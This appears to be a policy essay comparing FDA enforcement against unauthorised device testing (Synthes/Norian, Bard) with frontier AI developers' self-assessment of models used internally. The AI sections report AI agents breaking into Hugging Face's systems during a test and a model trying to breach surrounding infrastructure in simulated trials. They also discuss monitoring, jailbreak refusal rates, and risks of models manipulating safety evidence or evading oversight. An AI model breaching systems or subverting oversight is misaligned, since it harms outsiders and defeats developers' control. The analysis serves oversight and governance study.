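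In November 2003 Synthes staff drafted a proposal that recommended applying for an IDE after all, noting that a competitor had recently done so for its own cement. Synthes never sent the proposal to the FDA. In December it approved a guide for surgeons that left out the warning about compression fractures and included X-rays of the first patient who died.

### The case for Synthes and its executives

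Surgeons were already using acrylic cement off-label for these fractures, and vertebroplasty was spreading independently of Synthes. The company complained to the FDA that no competitor's bone filler had to carry the same warning. Defense lawyers argued that the agency's wording about bone stability was confusing. This argument is weaker for the period after February 2003, when a Synthes employee asked the FDA whether the company could recommend XR for compression fractures if surgeons also used screws. Two days later, an FDA reviewer answered that it could not, because this was a new use that needed premarket approval and clinical data.

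The government never proved that the cement killed anyone, according to a Dow Jones report that the trade site OrthoStreams reposted. Fortune reported that the autopsy in the third case found foreign material in the blood vessels of the lungs, but that the long attempt at resuscitation made the results inconclusive. The uncertainty is partly due to how Synthes ran the tests, because a proper trial would have had a protocol for investigating deaths and probably a comparison group.

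Prosecutors charged four executives, who had different degrees of responsibility. Walsh joined in 2003, after the first death and the decision against an IDE study. Richard Bohner, a vice president, urged colleagues in January 2003 to tell sales staff not to promote XR off-label, such as for compression fractures, but no such message went out. Michael Huggins, who ran the North American business, wrote in May 2002 that he was having second thoughts. All four pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor without admitting that they had taken part in the company's crime. The sentencing judge, Legrome Davis, concluded that they had known of the crime and participated in it, though he agreed that Bohner had made some attempts to object.

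### Bard and "disaster checking"

Bard's device was a new version of one that the FDA had already approved, so the case is closer to the modification exemption. Bard's USCI division made catheters for angioplasty, in which a doctor threads a small balloon into a clogged heart artery and inflates it. USCI had the whole American market in the early 1980s but lost about half of it by the end of the decade. USCI warned doctors on the label of its Probe A catheter not to turn it more than once in the same direction, because the balloon could wrap around the wire, fail to deflate and block the artery. Doctors sometimes needed to turn it further, so USCI designed Probe B, which could turn more than once without wrapping.

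LSU Law's *Clinical Trial Issues Result in Criminal Prosecution*, a summary of a 2001 appeal in the case, reports that the USCI division began shipping Probe B in late October 1988 to learn how it performed in patients. USCI called this "disaster checking" and wanted to know how far the catheter could turn, how well it steered, and how it compared with Probe A. In its application for the change, the company told the FDA that laboratory testing had shown no effect on safety or effectiveness.

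There was evidence that the wire in the new design, Probe B, broke 25 times as often in patients as Probe A's. Probe B's metal tip also often came off, and the doctor then had to leave it in the artery or operate to remove it. Judge Wolf, who accepted the company's plea in *United States v. CR Bard, Inc* (Wolf, 1994), recorded that the tip had broken off inside 50 patients, at least 17 of whom had bypass surgery. Two other patients died during or soon after procedures with a different Bard catheter. The judge made no finding that the company's crimes had caused the deaths or injuries.

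Bard pleaded guilty to 391 felonies, 98 of them for shipping devices for human testing without approval. Most of the others concerned unapproved changes to products, an unapproved factory and false or missing information. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Admit Selling Bad Heart Catheters* (1993) reported that prosecutors also charged six current and former officials, including the chief executive. Bard told the paper it regretted the conduct and that patients' welfare was a primary concern.

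Three of the officials went to trial. They argued that Probe B was riskier than Probe A only when a doctor turned it more than once, which the label told doctors not to do. The change therefore did not affect the catheter's safety in its intended use, they said, and they could reasonably have believed that testing it needed no IDE. A jury convicted them in 1995, and they received 18-month prison sentences. In 2001 the appeals court vacated the convictions and ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had not properly explained how a reasonable belief about the law could be a defense. The court also found substantial evidence that the officials were guilty.

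The defense fits poorly with the reason for the redesign. USCI changed the catheter because doctors were turning it further than the label allowed, and there was evidence that sales staff promoted Probe B as safe for up to ten turns. The officials said this violated company policy and that they didn't know about it. Clinica's *Former Bard executives sentenced for FDA evasion*, an undated trade report, says that three former Bard executives pleaded guilty to charges that were about eight years old. The pleas would therefore date from about 2001 and presumably took the place of a second trial.

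### The penalties

Shipping a device without the approval or IDE it needs is a misdemeanor, even if the shipper meant no harm and knew of no violation. It becomes a felony if prosecutors prove an intent to defraud or mislead, or if the defendant has a previous conviction under the same section. An executive can be guilty of the misdemeanor without taking part in it. Under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United States v. Park*, prosecutors must prove only that the executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so.

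The distinction between felony and misdemeanor charges matters most for people who honestly misjudge whether they are running a study. The Bard officials faced felony charges, so a reasonable belief that they needed no IDE could be a defense. The same belief would not have been a defense to the misdemeanor that the Synthes executives admitted.

| Defendant | Offense | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Norian | One felony conspiracy and 110 misdemeanors | $22.5 million fine |
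| Synthes | One misdemeanor | $669,800 in fines and forfeiture |
| Huggins and Thomas Higgins, president of the spine division | One misdemeanor each | Nine months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Bohner | One misdemeanor | Eight months in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Walsh | One misdemeanor | Five months in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Bard | 391 felonies | $30.5 million criminal fine and a $30.5 million civil settlement |
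| A physician in Connecticut, 2001 | One misdemeanor for breaking the IDE rules | Six months' probation and repayment of $35,250 |

The penalties for Norian and Synthes come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2010), and the physician's sentence comes from an FDA enforcement summary. Norian's plea was much narrower than the 2009 indictment, which charged the company with 52 felonies, according to the department's *International Medical Device Maker and Four Executives Charged* (2009). The executives' prison terms were unusually severe for the offense. The advisory guidelines suggested no more than six months, and the department's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011) described the case as one of a few in which a misdemeanor under this law had sent executives to prison.

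Companies can face penalties beyond fines. Norian's conviction excluded it from Medicare and other federal health programs, so Synthes agreed to sell all of Norian's assets. Synthes also accepted a five-year compliance agreement with the health department's inspector general and paid $138,000 to settle claims that federal programs had paid for improper uses of the cement. The FDA suspended all its time limits for acting on Bard's applications, including those to test devices, so Bard could no longer treat the lack of a response as approval of a study.

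Whether these sums deter anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. The fines and forfeiture came to about $23.2 million, while the study Synthes chose not to run would have cost at least $1 million. Counting only those two figures, skipping the study would save money on average if the chance of prosecution were below about 4 percent. The true threshold would be higher because Synthes also hoped to reach the market years earlier. It sold the Norian business for $22 million, and Johnson & Johnson later bought Synthes for nearly $20 billion.

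Judge Wolf considered Bard's $61 million a real deterrent because it equaled the estimated gross sales from the illegal activity, well above the profit. He told other companies that anyone who broke the law "will be caught". That is hard to check, because nobody can count the tests that the FDA never hears about. If half of violators escape, a penalty equal to sales costs them on average only half of sales, which may be less than the profit. He had a stronger argument for prosecuting individuals as well, and said he would have rejected the plea if prosecutors had not done so. A company can bear a fine more easily than an executive can bear a prison sentence, though Bard was still paying its former chief executive his full salary and covering the legal fees of all six officials.

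### How the cases came to light

The Norian investigation began with a tip about off-label marketing. According to Fortune, an FDA investigator told Synthes about the tip when he arrived unannounced at its headquarters on May 11, 2004. By then, the test market had been running in some form for almost two years. Prosecutors said several employees gave the investigator false or misleading answers.

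By early 2004 the FDA had received reports of the two emergencies in 2001, the second and third deaths, and some of the clotting research, which the surgeons who did it had sent in themselves. Each report could look like one surgeon's off-label operation that had gone badly, or a laboratory finding about one cement. Apart from the tip, the agency had no evidence that a single company had chosen the surgeons, trained them and collected their results. Under an IDE, the FDA would have had those facts from the start.

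Warnings inside Synthes did not reach the FDA, as far as the record shows. A regulatory employee objected in 2000, after hearing of the project in a chance conversation, and believed he had stopped it. Lambert wrote to the chief executive. Bard received a great deal of evidence of broken wires in early 1989 but declined to order a voluntary recall, although members of its crisis team urged one. The FDA later said that Bard's faulty catheters came off the market in 1989 and 1990.

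It is less clear what first led investigators to Bard. Judge Wolf found it remarkable that the case had no public whistle-blower. He wrote that employees who voiced doubts had faced implicit threats to their jobs, and that nobody seemed to feel safe going to the FDA. Any system that relies on insiders has this weakness, because the people who know that a product release is really a study usually work for the company that benefits from it.

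Patients and their families were the least able to notice that a device was being tested without an exemption. One family learned from a newspaper that a Bard catheter had been used in the procedure during which their relative died. The daughter of the third Norian patient had assumed that her mother died because surgery is dangerous at 83. A federal agent telephoned her in November 2011, nearly eight years after the death, and told her about the cement.

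## What does this record show for AI developers that rate their own unreleased models?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, make the first judgment about how dangerous their unreleased models are. If a model stays inside the company, that judgment is usually also the final one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that explains how they make these judgments. US law does not require an outside board or agency to agree before they use a model in-house.

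### Use inside the company

In internal deployment, a developer's employees use its model for practical work before the model is released to the public, if it ever is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes this from research, in which models train and run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and from external deployment to customers.

In-house use of a model can be riskier than public use because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the company may configure the model differently, give it privileged access and use it for high-stakes work. A leg cuff cannot alter its trial records, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the possibility that a model used heavily at an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

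Outsiders also learn less about in-house use. Users notice when a public product misbehaves, and the company often fixes it, but an in-house model has no outside users to report problems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies use their models internally. It also said that economic and strategic incentives would probably increase the number of systems that never leave the company.

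In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not doing practical work for employees. Under OpenAI's own division between research and internal deployment, the break-in seems to belong to the research stage, so a safety rule that began at internal deployment would have started too late.

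### How three companies classify their models

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, 2025, under revision | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four, including help with chemical or biological weapons, and automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" capability | "Tracked" and "Critical" capability levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" |
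| Who else reviews | The board and a trust, and outside reviewers in some cases | A board committee, and outside assessors in a pilot program | Internal and external experts as needed |
| Who learns of it | The public, every three to six months, and within 30 days of Anthropic finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | The public, through announcements such as those about Astra | Government authorities, if Google finds an unmitigated, material risk to public safety and thinks that telling them would help |

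The OpenAI column combines OpenAI's 2026 post, its *Preparedness Framework*, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The last column comes from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its governance section is one short paragraph. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk criticized that section as thin and too reliant on internal judgment.

These thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, while the FDA's test concerns what could happen to the subjects of a particular study. Anthropic, for example, considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing normally grows 9-fold in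 a year, it would grow 81-fold.

Companies cannot measure exactly whether a model has crossed this threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. A device sponsor in a similarly close case might ask the FDA for a determination.

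The three frameworks also treat comparison with other products differently than the FDA does. A sponsor cannot avoid FDA review by showing that a changed pacemaker is no more dangerous than the old one. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can also rely on such an argument, but if it plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust is a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. At both companies, the people who classify the model and the people who argue for going ahead work for the same employer.

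Developers' policies cover internal use unevenly. Google requires its main capability assessment before a model's first external release. If a model reaches a level at which outsiders could misuse it, Google's deployment safeguards apply only to external use, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient for its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, Google also requires a review before any "high-risk internal deployment". Anthropic must include an internal model in its risk reports only if it has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

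In all three cases the company decides whether an internal model belongs in the category that triggers review. This resembles a device maker's decision that its project is not a study, as with Norian's bone cement. If the company wrongly leaves a model out of the category, the later checks may never begin.

AI companies also write the definitions they apply, whereas a device sponsor can argue about what "serious risk" means but cannot change section 812.3(m). Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a lead author of the current approach, notes that Anthropic could always revise its own commitments. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's attention to misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) during internal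 use. But it argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra, and it announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

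- without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish

OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to apply the stricter treatment. The IDE rule doesn't require sponsors to do the same, so an unsure sponsor can call its study nonsignificant-risk and try to persuade an institutional review board to agree.

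OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every run in which the model used software tools. A device sponsor has to classify a study before anyone uses the device on a subject, but OpenAI had already built Astra and was running it when it reached this conclusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools.

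OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and did not restart its largest planned run until August 28. Under its new procedure, if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

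OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

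The published evidence mainly concerns a browser, its engine and an operating system, while the first condition requires success against "many" systems. An outside reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had more evidence than it published or decided that the published evidence was close enough to justify the stricter rating.

In the same post, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. The true risk could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's refusals.

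OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 percent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, with its most advanced cyber capabilities limited to selected testers. The release came 27 days after the first announcement, close to the 30 days the FDA has to review an IDE application. OpenAI had said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test the model, but OpenAI itself decided to release it.

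Sponsors of device studies have a reason to prefer the lower rating, but OpenAI chose the higher one even though it brought delay. Different incentives may explain part of the difference, though this is an inference. A Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is, and OpenAI could still release the model after judging its own safeguards adequate, whereas a device sponsor that chooses "significant risk" hands the next decision to the FDA. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a second model the same rating in November and released it to vetted customers that day. But it has held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

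OpenAI is now changing the rules it applied. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that most of the framework dated from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If companies adopted this, some of the review would come earlier, closer to when a device sponsor must go to its review board.

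### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a system in which companies must disclose little about how they develop and use models internally, and most duties begin when they release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

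This gives California regular notices from companies that have classified their own risks. The FDA gave up such notices in 1980. The state receives only a summary, though, and the law does not let it overrule the company's assessment or require state approval before internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

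New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports from large developers, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have a safety framework and to send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, but the legal duties behind the code apply mainly when a company places a model on the European market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* noted that some governance frameworks could in theory cover internal deployment, so a company could argue that they don't.

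### Assessors inside the laboratories

AI developers have voluntarily agreed to some outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI also joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed under it to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also reported that California had sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

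Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows what these terms can mean in practice. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, six people will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to check whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

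Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

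These assessors can examine unreleased models, source code and training data, while a review board mostly reads what the sponsor writes. But a board can refuse a study, and FDA inspectors can read and copy a sponsor's records without negotiating terms. The assessors have neither power under these agreements.

### Published comparisons with the FDA

Most comparisons of AI oversight with the FDA focus on approval for sale, which is a poor match for a model that a company never sells. *Certified Safe* (2024) is closer to investigational use, because it proposes that a regulator approve the largest AI projects both before training and before deployment. It urges serious consideration of this regime and recommends several steps for governments to take before applying it to frontier models.

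Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites. They argue that a simple copy of the FDA's approval system would fit frontier AI badly, because it is hard to define the product to be approved and to know what harms to look for. They add that AI may harm people who don't use it, and that many parties share the work of developing and deploying a model. The first two objections also apply to an investigational exemption, but less strongly, because an IDE covers a described study of limited size, which the FDA can approve in stages.

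Confidentiality is another problem in both fields. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the FDA's rule on trade secrets and confidential commercial information in its references. The rule is a plausible precedent because it lets a company give the agency information without revealing it to competitors.

### The two systems compared

The assessments in the right-hand column are inferences from the frameworks and laws described above.

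| Feature | Device studies | AI models in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition with examples | One federal definition, with FDA lists of examples on both sides | Each company's own thresholds; earlier ratings are the nearest thing to examples |
| Second decider that can stop the work | An IRB, often at another organization | The company's own board or trust, in some cases |
| Regulator with the last word | The FDA | None in the United States |
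| Notice of an overruled rating | Sponsor tells the FDA within five working days | No legal duty to tell anyone outside |
| Deadline for reporting harm | Ten working days for an unanticipated adverse effect | Fifteen days in California, or 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |
| Consent | Required from subjects, with narrow exceptions | No equivalent for outsiders |

The review boards that serve as second deciders in the device system are far from reliable, as the GAO's test of three of them showed, but they give an outsider a chance to object. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered a model Critical and the company's leadership disagreed, the public might never learn of it. Anthropic does more than the other developers to open its judgments to dissent. It sends internal feedback on each risk report to its board and trust, shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and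 lets staff report violations anonymously. These measures would make it harder to suppress a warning, though warnings inside Synthes apparently never reached the FDA.

Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers also address the kind of conflict of interest that fees create for independent IRBs. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The trust must approve the choice. But Anthropic commits to an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot block the model.

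### Where the comparison fails

A review board protects people whom the investigator can identify, inform and ask for consent. Hugging Face's staff were not taking part in OpenAI's test and had no chance to refuse. The FDA's definition of significant risk would not have covered them either, because it includes only serious risk to "a subject". An AI rule modeled closely on section 812.3(m) would leave out the people most likely to suffer if a model escapes, so its definition would need to include risk to outsiders.

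Timing is also harder for AI developers. A board can judge the leg-cuff study from its protocol because the company already knows roughly what the cuff does. A developer may not know a model's capabilities until it has trained and tested the model, and more training changes them. A single determination at the start would therefore not be enough. The closest device precedent is probably staged approval.

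Competition also affects the two fields differently. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Device sponsors compete too, but the IDE rule applies to all of them, so a company that follows it does not fall behind rivals that may lawfully ignore it. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. OpenAI has similarly called for shared thresholds, with developers proving their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it* (2026, title translated from Ukrainian).

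The FDA's two reasons for delegating also do not apply equally to AI. The first was the burden of reviewing every low-risk study, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an agency could read every rating they made. The second was that the danger depends on details the sponsor knows best. This is at least as true of AI developers, whose staff understand their unreleased models better than any regulator does. It is a good reason to let the developer write the first assessment, and the FDA gave it in 1978, when the agency still expected to see the sponsor's assessment.
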